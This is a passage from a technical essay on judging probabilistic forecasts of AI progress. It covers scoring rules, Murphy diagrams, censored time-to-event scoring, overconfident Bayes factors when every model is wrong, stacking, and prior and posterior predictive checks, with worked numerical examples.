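D's mistake is also easier to correct than C's. Anyone with a long enough record of D's forecasts could read "10%" as 0% and "90%" as 75%, and lower the score to 0.075. Nobody can improve C's forecasts this way, because C gives every question the same probability. This is a good reason to value resolution highly, but the correction requires a record of questions with known outcomes. No such record exists for forecasts of transformative AI, so a reader has to use the stated probability as it is.

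Resolution alone can't identify a good forecaster because, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, it ignores direction. A forecaster who says 0% for everything that happens and 100% for everything that doesn't has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but also the highest possible resolution, because anyone who knew to reverse the forecasts could predict every outcome perfectly.

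Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extends the decomposition to other kinds of forecast and argues that checking calibration alone leaves out how much information a forecast contains. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, average forecasts of inflation and growth are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in these forecasts and traced the decline to a loss of resolution. The resolution of the Bank of England's forecasts also fell with horizon, gradually approaching zero, and their miscalibration often rose. A forecaster's good calibration over a few months is therefore weak evidence that they know anything about the next decade.

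The decomposition needs enough questions in each group. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, every group has one question, its observed frequency is 0% or 100%, and the miscalibration term equals the whole Brier score. Evaluators often merge nearby probabilities into bins, but the result then depends on where they put the boundaries. Arnold and colleagues instead estimate the frequencies with isotonic regression, which assumes that events with a higher stated probability happen at least as often as those with a lower one. They apply the same idea to the CRPS.

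### Why can two proper scores disagree?

A decision-maker doesn't need every probability to be accurate. Suppose a company can pay $20,000 for a precaution that would prevent a $100,000 loss. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 20%, the ratio of the cost to the loss. Forecasts of 3% and 15% therefore lead to the same decision, which is not to pay.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, use this kind of decision to explain scoring rules. For a user who acts when the stated probability is above a threshold $\theta$, the elementary score is

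- $\theta$ if the user acts and the event doesn't happen,
- $1-\theta$ if the user doesn't act and the event happens,
- 0 otherwise.

The score measures how much the user lost compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, as a fraction of the possible loss. In the company's case, the score is 0.2 for a needless precaution. It is 0.8 for a missed one, because the company suffers the whole loss but saves the price of the precaution.

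Every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted combination of elementary scores, one for each probability threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights each threshold $\theta$ by $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 1,000 at 99.9%, so it penalizes a confident miss much more heavily than the Brier score does.

A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score. The curves of C and D do cross:

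| Threshold | C's elementary score | D's elementary score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.015 | 0.015 |

D is far better for users with thresholds in the middle of the range, but someone who should act only when the probability is above 80% does better with C. They would act on all of D's 90% forecasts, although these events happen only 75% of the time, whereas C's 30% forecasts would correctly lead them to do nothing. The same is true for any threshold between 75% and 90%, so a proper score that gave enough weight to this range would rank C first.

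The Brier and log scores can disagree in the same way. Suppose 99 out of 100 events happen, and forecaster E gave each a 95% chance while forecaster F gave each a 99.99% chance. F has the better Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0115), but E has the better log penalty (0.081 against 0.092). Over the 100 events, that is a Bayes factor of about 3 in E's favour. F's forecasts are better for users with thresholds from 95% to 99%, and E's for users with thresholds from 99% to 99.99%. The first range is four times as wide, but the log score gives much more weight to the second. Posterior odds use the log score, so they would favour E even if every user had a threshold of 97%.

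More data wouldn't settle the matter, because the true frequency is 99% and both forecasters are wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. All proper scores agree, on average, if both forecasters make ideal use of what they know and one knows everything the other does. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) describes this as the only case where agreement is guaranteed. Two rival models of AI progress are unlikely to meet either condition.

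Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters who had answered the same 21 questions, using artificial data designed to resemble a real forecasting survey. The curves crossed in 42 of the 45 possible pairs. In the other three, one forecaster was at least as good at every threshold. Real forecasts of US recessions were easier to rank. Over 186 quarters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters beat a simple model based on interest rates at every threshold when forecasting the current quarter, though the advantage was statistically clear only at low thresholds. Nguyen and Fithian use the same diagrams to compare ways of estimating time horizons.

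Someone who can choose the scoring rule after seeing the outcomes may therefore be able to choose the winner. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends fixing the rule before looking at the data and telling the forecasters what it is. If the evaluator knows how harmful each kind of mistake would be, the rule should weight mistakes accordingly. Weather services and publishers of AI forecasts have many users with different thresholds, so a Murphy diagram is more informative for them than any single score.

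### How calibration and Brier scores mislead in tests of AI forecasters

Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters usually report some combination of the Brier score, the log score, accuracy and calibration. Paleka and colleagues describe a case in which the worse forecaster is better calibrated. A hundred cardinals meet to elect a pope, and two forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of being chosen. One gives every cardinal 1%. The other gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest.

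The first forecaster appears perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the hundred 1% events happened. The second appears miscalibrated, since one of the five 10% events happened and none of the 0.5% events did. Yet the second forecast is more useful, and it does better on both proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 and a log penalty of 0.032 against 0.056.

The example is a little unfair to calibration. The second forecaster gave the five front-runners a total probability of 50%, and a front-runner's victory is no evidence against that. The forecaster looks miscalibrated because the example counts a hundred questions about one election as separate tests. The same counting makes a forecaster who gave every cardinal 1% look perfectly calibrated whoever wins.

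A different problem with Brier scores is that they depend heavily on the choice of questions. If events happen 5% of the time, someone who always says 5% scores 0.0475. That is almost twice as good as D's 0.09, although D had real knowledge and this forecaster has none. Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly, but each can be compared with the score from always stating that set's base rate. D's score is 57% lower than that baseline, while the other forecaster's is equal to it.

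When easy and hard questions are averaged together, even perfect knowledge of rare events can improve the score only slightly. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who answers the 5% questions perfectly, but knows only the base rate for the others, scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the 5% questions, but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.1 and wins. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in unlikely disasters.

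Paleka and colleagues conclude that every common measure has problems, and recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. They also warn about forecasters who take correlated gambles to finish first. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest forecasts get the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of winning.

### Scoring a date before the event has happened

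Most forecasts of AI milestones can't yet be scored against the actual date, because the milestone hasn't been reached. Scoring only the forecasts for milestones already reached favors people who expected everything to happen soon.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated products that fail after six months on average. Their best forecaster uses all the available information correctly. A pessimist has the same information but underestimates how much longer each product will last. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. On the failed products alone, the pessimist's CRPS was 0.24 and the best forecaster's was 0.32. Lower is better, so the score ranked the pessimist above the best forecaster.

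The solution is to count the products that are still working, and to score each forecast only on what it implied about the period up to the cut-off date $\tau$. For the log penalty, this gives

$$\begin{cases} -\ln f(t) & \text{if the event happened at } t < \tau \\ -\ln\left(1 - F(\tau)\right) & \text{if it has not happened by } \tau \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the forecast's probability density. For the CRPS, the evaluator simply stops the integral at $\tau$. Both scores remain proper for the period they cover, and both can handle a forecaster who gives some probability to "never". When Taggart and colleagues applied them with cut-offs of six and twelve months, the best forecaster came first every time.

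The order of the imperfect forecasters still depended on the cut-off. One, an optimist, had the same information as the best forecaster but expected products to last too long. Another had less information but used it correctly. With a six-month cut-off, the optimist had the better CRPS (0.38 against 0.44, where lower is better). With a twelve-month cut-off, the optimist had the worse score (0.94 against 0.92). A ranking of timeline models in 2026 could likewise change by 2036 even if the forecasts stayed the same.

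The choice of which summary of a forecast to publish also matters. Taggart and colleagues prove that an evaluator can score a median date fairly before the event happens, but not, in general, a mean date. Two forecasts can give identical probabilities up to the cut-off, so that the data so far can't distinguish between them, and still have very different means because one allows for a much longer delay afterwards.

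Suppose that forecaster X gave a 30% chance that an AI milestone would be reached by a certain date, forecaster Y gave 5%, and the date has passed without it. X gave this outcome 70% and Y gave it 95%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, in favour of Y. A reader who began with even odds should now assign Y a posterior probability of 58%.

This is very little evidence, well below the factor of 3 at which Kass and Raftery begin to treat evidence as worth noting. If the milestone had been reached, the ratio would have been 6 to 1 in favour of X, so a reader can learn much more from a milestone that is reached than from one that is missed. It would take ten independent milestones, all with the same forecasts and all missed, to favour Y by 20 to 1, and AI milestones are rarely independent.

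Someone who had called the milestone impossible would have a perfect score so far, better than Y's. Every forecaster who gave it 5% has the same log score as Y, whether they expect it next year or next century.

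## What do posterior odds mean when every candidate model is wrong?

If one of the candidate models is true, posterior odds of 4 to 1 mean that the first model is four times as likely as the second to be true. If every candidate is false, the odds instead show which of the two is closer to the truth by one particular measure, and they often greatly exaggerate how clear the difference is.

### Closed and open sets of models

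The usual terms for whether a set of models contains the true one come from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) summarises them. A set is "M-closed" if it contains the process that produced the data, although nobody knows which model that is. It is "M-open" if it doesn't contain that process and nobody can write the process down. In the intermediate case, "M-complete", the true model exists outside the set, but analysts use the simpler candidates because they are easier to compute with or explain.

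A set of candidate models is closed if one of them is true, as when a gambler knows that a casino is using either a fair die or one loaded in a known way. Trend models of AI progress form an open set, because nobody thinks that a curve with two or three parameters produces the time horizon of next year's best AI system. That time horizon depends on research ideas, chip purchases and decisions inside several companies.

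The standard formula for the posterior probability of a model makes no allowance for this:

$$P(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_j p(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

The denominator of each model's posterior probability sums over only the candidates, so their probabilities add up to 1 however badly they all predicted the data. The denominator cancels out of the odds, but converting the odds into probabilities requires it, and so assumes that the list of candidates is complete. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that software for averaging models typically makes the same assumption by default.

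In the earlier example with three AI systems, model B beat model A by 900 billion to 1, so B's posterior probability was almost exactly 1. Suppose someone had also written down a model C in advance, with the same stated error, and its forecasts turned out half a doubling too low each time. C would beat B by about 13,000 to 1. B's probability would fall to about 1 in 13,000, but its odds against A would still be 900 billion to 1.

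*The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, makes the same point with a murder case in which the evidence still favours the butler over the maid after an earl confesses.

The blog also includes a numerical example found by accident during software testing. All 12 zombies observed were hungry. One hypothesis was that exactly 25% of zombies are hungry, and the other was that the share is between 0 and 25%, with every value equally likely. The Bayes factor was 13 in favour of exactly 25%, even though the chance of 12 hungry zombies in a row under that hypothesis is about 1 in 17 million. With a billion zombies, all hungry, the Bayes factor would be a billion and one.

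### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the closest model

More data will usually make the posterior settle on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. For a true distribution $g$ and a model $f$, this is

$$D(g \,\|\, f) = \sum_x g(x) \log \frac{g(x)}{f(x)}$$

where the sum covers all possible outcomes $x$. It equals the log score that a forecaster loses, on average per observation, by using $f$ instead of the truth. It is zero if $f$ matches $g$ exactly and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a 40% chance, the divergence is

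$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.020$$

If the observations are independent, each one shifts the log odds between two models, on average, by the difference between their divergences. These shifts add up, so even a tiny difference eventually produces enormous odds. If two models have divergences of 1.000 and 1.001, the log odds in favour of the first will average 10 after 10,000 observations, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Both models are terrible, since each typically gives an observation only about 37% of the probability that the true distribution gives it, but the odds don't reflect this because they depend only on the difference between the divergences.

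Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved an early version of the limit result. Under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set that Berk called the "asymptotic carrier". This set contains only the true parameter value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if the model is wrong, and Berk gave an example of the latter in which the posterior never settles. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to much more flexible models and showed that the posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

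### Two equally wrong models of a fair coin

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) compares two models of a fair coin that is flipped 1,000 times. One model gives heads a 40% chance and the other gives it 60%. Both are equally far from the truth, so a sensible reader would probably want the final odds to be close to even.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds are therefore 0.405 times the excess of heads over tails. Over 1,000 flips, that excess has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 31.6, so the log odds have a standard deviation of about 12.8. A chance deviation of one standard deviation therefore gives odds of more than 300,000 to 1.

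The odds stay below 100 to 1 in both directions only if the number of heads is between 495 and 505, which happens in about 27% of runs. In the other 73%, the odds favor one of the two models by more than 100 to 1. If two analysts each flip the coin 1,000 times, they have about a one in four chance of reaching opposite conclusions, both at odds of more than 100 to 1. More flips make such disagreement more likely, and with a million flips the odds are this extreme in over 99% of runs. If one of the models had been true, the chance of getting odds of 100 to 1 against it would have been at most 1%, whatever the number of flips.

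The problem remains when one model is slightly better than the other. If the first model gives heads a 42% chance instead of 40%, it is closer to the truth than the 60% model. After 1,000 flips, the log odds in its favour average 7.4, but their standard deviation is 11.5. Yang and Zhu calculate that the worse model gets a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of runs. The posterior eventually favours the better model, because the average grows in proportion to the number of flips and the standard deviation only with its square root, but this happens slowly. For every number of flips from 36 to 11,611, the worse model gets a posterior probability above 99% in more than 1% of runs.

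These results depend on the candidates being wrong in opposite directions. If the models instead give heads a 40% and a 42% chance, the evidence reliably favours the 42% model, because in every plausible run of a fair coin the share of heads is closer to 42% than to 40%. Trend models can easily be wrong in opposite directions, for example if one assumes too short a doubling time and the other too long.

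Yang and Zhu distinguish this "ugly" case from a "bad" one, where the two models make the same predictions once fitted to a large amount of data. In the bad case, the posterior probability varies at random from one data set to the next instead of jumping to 0 or 1. This is not very harmful, because anyone who looks at the fitted models will see that they agree.

The easy solution to the coin problem is to allow every probability between the two candidates. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes this point with candidates of 20% and 80%. An analyst comparing two fixed doubling times could also estimate the doubling time instead. Yao and colleagues prefer this approach too when it is practical. However, it helps only if extending the model brings it closer to the truth. Letting the doubling time vary, for example, doesn't help if growth isn't exponential.

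*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) suggests a more cautious reading when all the models may be wrong, in which extreme odds, such as a million to 1, are a reason to reject the losing model but don't confirm the winning one. In the coin example this reading is always correct, because the losing model is always false, but it gives no guidance on what to forecast.

### Overconfident probabilities in economics, neuroscience and biology

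Real data sets show the same pattern. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, examined published comparisons where the posterior put nearly all its weight on one model although other measures of fit or forecasting ability showed no strong preference. To find out why, they derived how much the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions varies from one sample to the next. A simplified version, for models with weak priors and the same fixed error size, is

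$$\text{Var}(\log \text{BF}) \approx \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{assumed}}}\right)^4 \left(\Delta + \frac{q}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the sum of the squared gaps between the two models' best approximations to the truth at each observation, divided by the true error variance. The number $q$ is roughly how many parameters belong to only one of the models, and the $\sigma$s are the true and assumed standard deviations of the errors. The odds are therefore least stable when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have many unshared parameters, and when the assumed standard deviation is smaller than the true one. Oelrich and colleagues identify the same three causes.

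Suppose two trend curves fitted to 24 AI systems typically differ by half a standard deviation of the true errors, and each has one parameter of its own. Then $\Delta$ is 6, $q/2$ is 1, and the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of 2.6, so one standard deviation of luck changes the odds by a factor of 14. If both models assume the errors are half their true size, the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor is four times as large, and the same amount of luck changes the odds by a factor of almost 40,000. Analysts of AI progress can easily underestimate the errors this way if they treat systems tested on the same tasks as independent observations.

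Oelrich and colleagues document overconfidence in two prominent applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience. They also note that a moderately different sample can move most of the probability to another model. A reader who sees only the published probability has no reason to suspect this.

Yang and Zhu are mainly interested in evolutionary trees, where near-certain posterior probabilities are so common that biologists usually report only those below 100%. The first Bayesian analysis of such trees, in 1996, gave a probability of 0.9999 to a tree of the great apes based on 739 DNA sites. That tree was biologically reasonable, but other analyses have given very high probabilities to trees that contradict one another.

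Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from a known evolutionary tree, with some sites evolving faster than others, and analysed it with a model that assumed all sites evolve at the same rate. Every candidate was therefore wrong about the rates, but one had the right tree. With 10,000 sites, the right tree received a posterior probability below 1% in 25% of data sets, and a wrong tree received more than 99% in about 17%.

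Yang and Zhu argue that this sensitivity to ordinary simplifications is undesirable, even if the method follows correctly from the axioms of probability. They take seriously the objection that the analyst is at fault for leaving out the true model, but it doesn't satisfy them. Biologists have spent three decades building elaborate models of DNA evolution, and all of them are still simplifications.

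### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science call a more general version of this problem the bad lot objection. Bas van Fraassen raised it in 1989 against inference to the best explanation, the practice of concluding that the best available explanation of some evidence is true. The available explanations are only those somebody has thought of. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* explains that if all of them are false, even someone skilled at picking the best one will reach a false conclusion.

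Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) argue in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that anyone who infers that the best theory on a list is true needs some reason to think that the truth is probably on the list. Ranking the theories doesn't provide one. Van Fraassen doesn't have to show that the truth is usually missing, because he claimed only that the best theory may be the best of a bad lot.

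Schupbach (2013) replies that the objection, if serious, applies to every form of inference, and that a method shouldn't be faulted for failing at something it wasn't designed to do. This defence works well when posterior odds are used only to compare models, but it doesn't justify using the winning model's forecasts because of those odds.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, accepts that van Fraassen refuted careless versions of inference to the best explanation and proposes a stricter one, in which people must first have justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations. This makes the inference a method for the later stages of an inquiry. By this standard, someone who has compared an exponential trend only with a straight line can't yet infer either, because curves that accelerate or level off are just as easy to think of.

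### Can "none of these" have a probability?

A catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", can reserve some prior probability for the case where every named model is wrong, but it has no definite likelihood because it doesn't give the data any particular probability. Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, so it can't determine how much probability the catch-all should gain from the named models when they predict badly.

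In simple cases, a rough stand-in for the missing models is enough. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses. If the only candidates are two models that put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, with equal priors, the 60% model gets a posterior probability of 99.97%. Now suppose a catch-all model, under which the chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, gets 1% of the prior, and the other two split the rest equally. The posterior odds then favor the catch-all over the 60% model by about 12,000 to 1. They would still favor it with a much smaller prior or a somewhat different catch-all.

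The three AI systems are less forgiving. Suppose models A and B each start with 45%, and the catch-all gets 10%. Someone might interpret "none of these" as meaning that each horizon could be anywhere in some wide range, with every doubling equally likely. The result depends heavily on the range:

| Range of horizons allowed by the catch-all | Posterior probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|
| 1 minute to 17 hours | 96% |
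| 1 minute to 2 years | 77% |
| A twentieth of a second to 2 years | 49% |

None of these ranges is obviously the right one. In all three versions, the probability of "none of these" rises from 10% to about half or more, which is at least a warning that the candidate models may all be wrong. But the exact probability depends on an arbitrary choice of range, and if the catch-all is the most probable option, its prediction is too vague to use.

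Biologists have tried something similar by giving prior probability to a star-shaped tree, in which all the species split at once. This removes the false certainty in simulations where the star tree is true. Yang and Zhu object that such a tree may be biologically implausible and that the posterior becomes extremely sensitive to the prior.

Gelman and Yao (2020) argue in *Holes in Bayesian statistics* that the difficulty is more basic than choosing a range. Scientists use a model until it fails, then build a better one. They can't anticipate every improvement future models will need, so they can't include all those models in today's prior. A catch-all can represent the possibility that a model is missing, but it can't supply that model's predictions.

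Some AI safety proposals also depend on the true theory having a prior probability above zero. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a guardrail that blocks an AI system's actions if they are too likely to cause harm. Because the true probability of harm is unknown, the guardrail estimates it using a theory that is both plausible, given the data, and pessimistic about the action. They prove that, under this condition on the prior and with independent observations, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk once there is enough data. They note that if the true theory isn't among the candidates, belief concentrates on the theories closest to it. The estimate could then still be too low, because the closest theory may itself underestimate the danger.

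### Is the closest model good enough?

A forecaster may not care whether any model is true. In the long run, posterior odds favor the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the process generating the data, which is also the candidate with the best expected log score on further data from that process. A forecaster who has to pick a single candidate, and whose losses resemble the log score, can't do better than to pick that one.

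The closest of several wrong models may not be accurate at all, unlike Newton's laws, which are extremely accurate for most engineering. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* notes that in an open set, where no candidate is true, methods such as the Bayes factor eventually give all the weight to the closest model, which can still be arbitrarily far from the truth. Checking whether that model is close enough requires a test that doesn't compare it with another model.

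KL divergence can also be the wrong measure of closeness. Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, imagines a law that holds in every case except one. A model in which the law always holds assigns the exception zero probability, so it is certain to lose to a model that allows any success rate. Any practical person would still plan on the law holding. Navarro admits that the example is silly, since real laws allow for measurement error, but it shows that the log score may not measure what someone wants from a model.

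The strongest reason for doubt is that future data may not come "from the same process". Forecasters of AI progress want to know about systems that don't exist yet, which companies may build in new ways and whose horizons may be far longer than any in the data. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year for four years and then gradually levels off at 40. One model predicts that it will keep doubling, and another predicts that it will rise by 3 a year. After four years the first model has been exactly right and the second has been wrong every year, so the odds overwhelmingly favour doubling. After ten years the true value is close to 40, but the doubling model predicts 1,024 and the other predicts 31.

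Navarro describes a study of how people sort objects into categories. Navarro and a colleague asked people to judge how similar nine coloured shapes were. The best statistical summary of the judgements placed the shapes in a space with four dimensions, but it predicted very badly how people would sort the same shapes. A good prediction needed six dimensions, because people paid attention to features, such as whether a shape was a circle, that the simpler summary didn't represent separately. Collecting more similarity judgements would not have revealed the need for the two extra dimensions.

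Gelman and Yao note that the best time-series model for predicting one day ahead may not be the best for predicting one year ahead. The argument for relying on the model closest to the truth is therefore fairly convincing for forecasts of the next few AI systems, but much weaker for forecasts of a milestone many doublings away.

### Stacking and prediction pools

Another option is to stop asking which model is true and look for the most accurate mixture. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's forecast gets a weight equal to its posterior probability. With enough data, this usually means putting all the weight on one model. Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate. Yao and colleagues do this with the log score:

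$$\max_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

The weights $w_k$ can't be negative and must sum to 1. The term $y_{-i}$ means all the data except observation $i$, so each model predicts every observation without having seen it.

With 510 heads in 1,000 flips, stacking gives the 60% model a weight of 55% and the 40% model a weight of 45%. The combined forecast is a 51% chance of heads, one point from the true 50%, although both models are ten points off. Weighting the models by posterior probability instead gives a forecast of almost exactly 60%. More flips would bring the stacking weights closer to 50% each, whereas the posterior would usually become more extreme.

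Economists developed a similar method, called a prediction pool, for forecasts made over time. In *Optimal prediction pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2011) combined six models of daily changes in the S&P 500 share index. Only one model can keep any posterior probability as the data grow without limit, but the best pool used several, including some that were clearly inferior on their own. A poor model can get a positive weight if it does well on the days when the better ones fail badly. Geweke and Amisano also found that removing one model from the pool can reduce another's positive weight to zero. A model's weight therefore measures what it adds to the others, not the probability that it is right.

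In a blog post also called *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Gelman (2024) reports that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than Bayesian model averaging for a list of separate models. He calls the theory an open problem. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that stacking is the best Bayesian choice in large samples when a true model exists but isn't on the list. The proof doesn't extend to M-open settings, although other researchers have used stacking there with good results.

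Stacking also has practical drawbacks. If analysts don't trust any model to describe future data, they have to use past data as a substitute. This makes comparisons noisy when the models are similar, and the weights for two dozen AI systems would be very uncertain. Analysts must also assume that the future will resemble the past, so stacking is no safer than posterior odds for long extrapolations.

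A mixture also cannot correct an error that all the models share. If a coin lands heads 30% of the time, stacking the 40% and 60% models puts all the weight on 40%, and the forecast is still ten percentage points too high. Similarly, B's forecast was better than A's for all three AI systems, so stacking gives B a weight of 100%, as the posterior does in practice. Yet all three horizons were at least twice as long as B predicted, and any mixture with A would have been centred even lower.

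## How can one model be tested without a rival?

A probability model implies how well its own forecasts should do. If the model is right, its intervals will contain a known share of the outcomes and its log score will probably fall within a known range. An analyst can calculate that range and check whether the actual score falls inside it, without proposing a rival model.

### Strict confusion

One such test is based on surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the likelihood:

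$$s(D) = -\log_2 P(D \mid M)$$

With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and an outcome with a probability of 1/8 has three. A model's expected surprise is the average surprise over all the data sets it allows, weighted by the probabilities it gives them. *Strictly confused*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses its title phrase for a hypothesis that predicts the data much worse than it should if it were true, meaning that the actual surprise is far above the expected surprise.

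Suppose a model gives a coin a 90% chance of heads, and 20 flips produce 5 heads and 15 tails. Each head has a surprise of 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32 bits. Under the model, 20 flips produce 18 heads and 2 tails on average, so the expected total surprise is about 9.4 bits. The actual total is about 50.6 bits. The corresponding base-2 log-likelihoods are −9.4 and −50.6.

The 41 extra bits mean that this sequence is about 2.5 trillion times less likely than a typical one under the model. The surprise has a standard deviation of 4.3 bits, so the result is almost ten standard deviations too high. We can therefore see that the 90% model is wrong without comparing it with a fair coin or any other rival.

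A tiny likelihood alone doesn't show that a model is wrong. A fair-coin model gives every sequence of 100 flips a probability of $2^{-100}$, so the expected surprise and the actual surprise are always both 100 bits. The model wouldn't be strictly confused even if the flips came out as 100 heads in a row or as TTHH repeated 25 times. To reject it, an analyst needs either a rival, such as "pairs of tails and heads alternate", or a different statistic, such as the number of heads. For the same reason, comparing expected and actual surprise can never reject a forecaster who gives 50% on every yes-or-no question.

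Strict confusion also misses underconfident models. If the 90% coin lands heads 100 times in a row, the surprise is 15 bits, well below the expected 47, yet the model gives that result a probability of only about 1 in 38,000. To detect underconfidence, a test must also check whether the surprise is too low.

### Model B by its own standard

In the example with three AI systems, model B beat model A by about 900 billion to 1, but B's forecasts were too low by 3, 3 and 2 standard deviations. When errors are normally distributed, the surprise is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of squared standardised errors, so the test can use this sum.

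For B the sum is 22. If B were right, the sum would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each system, and would average 3. The probability of a sum of 22 or more is about 0.000065, or 1 in 15,000. B's 95% intervals give the same verdict:

| System | B's 95% interval | Observed horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 to 22 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Second | 16 to 63 minutes | 91 minutes |
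| Third | 65 to 252 minutes | 256 minutes |

All three horizons are outside their intervals, which would happen 1 time in 8,000 if the intervals were right and the errors independent.

If B had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the sum would have been 5.5. A sum at least that large has a probability of 14%, so B would have passed. Its central forecasts are therefore compatible with the data if the error bars are wider. But an analyst who widens them after seeing these three horizons needs to test the revised model on new systems.

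The figure of 1 in 15,000 also depends on B's assumption that the errors are independent. But a flaw in METR's shared tasks could push all three horizons up together. If a single shared error, with B's standard deviation of 0.5, caused all three misses, the average miss of 1.33 doublings would be 2.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.8%. That is still evidence against B, but over a hundred times weaker.

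### Prior and posterior predictive checks

Real trend models have unknown parameters, so there is no single forecast distribution to test until the analyst decides what to do about them. The statistician Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, started from the fact that a model together with its prior can be split into two factors:

$$p(D, \theta \mid M) = p(\theta \mid D, M)\; p(D \mid M)$$

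The first factor is the posterior for the parameters, which Box used for estimation. The second is the marginal likelihood, which he used for what he called criticism. He compared it with the values that the same model would usually produce, rather than dividing it by a rival's. To do this, he calculated the probability, under that model, of a data set with a marginal likelihood as low as the observed one or lower. This calculation, which statisticians call a prior predictive check, expresses strict confusion as a probability.

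In Box's example of ten trials, the prior for the success rate has a mean of 20% and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. The check gives a probability of 0.49 if three trials succeed, which signals no problem, but only 0.0013 if eight succeed. Yet the posterior after eight successes looks reasonable, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and nothing in it shows that the prior and the data clash. Box therefore held that the posterior can give no information about whether the model is adequate.

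A prior predictive check tests the prior along with the rest of the model, which is a drawback if someone chose the prior for convenience. For example, a trend model whose prior allows any doubling time up to 7,400 days is compatible with almost any set of horizons, so it would rarely fail the check.

The alternative is to fit the model first. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that Bayesians should be willing to calculate how often results would occur in repeated data, and statisticians usually credit that paper with the posterior predictive check. It works as follows:

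1. Fit the model and draw many parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the original size from each draw.
3. Calculate a test statistic, such as the largest error, for each simulated data set and for the real one.
4. Find the share of simulated data sets with a higher value than the real one. This share is the posterior predictive p-value.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, usually prefer to plot the real and simulated data and look for differences. In one project, Gelman and colleagues modelled how American voters' incomes affect their choice of party. They first assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They found this without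 calculating the posterior probability of either version of the model. The graphs also showed that letting the effect vary between states would repair the model, which a single p-value could not have shown.

Posterior predictive checks test a model on the same data used to fit it. The model has already adapted to that data, so it tends to pass. When a model is true, its p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5. A value of 0.2 may therefore be stronger evidence against the model than it appears.

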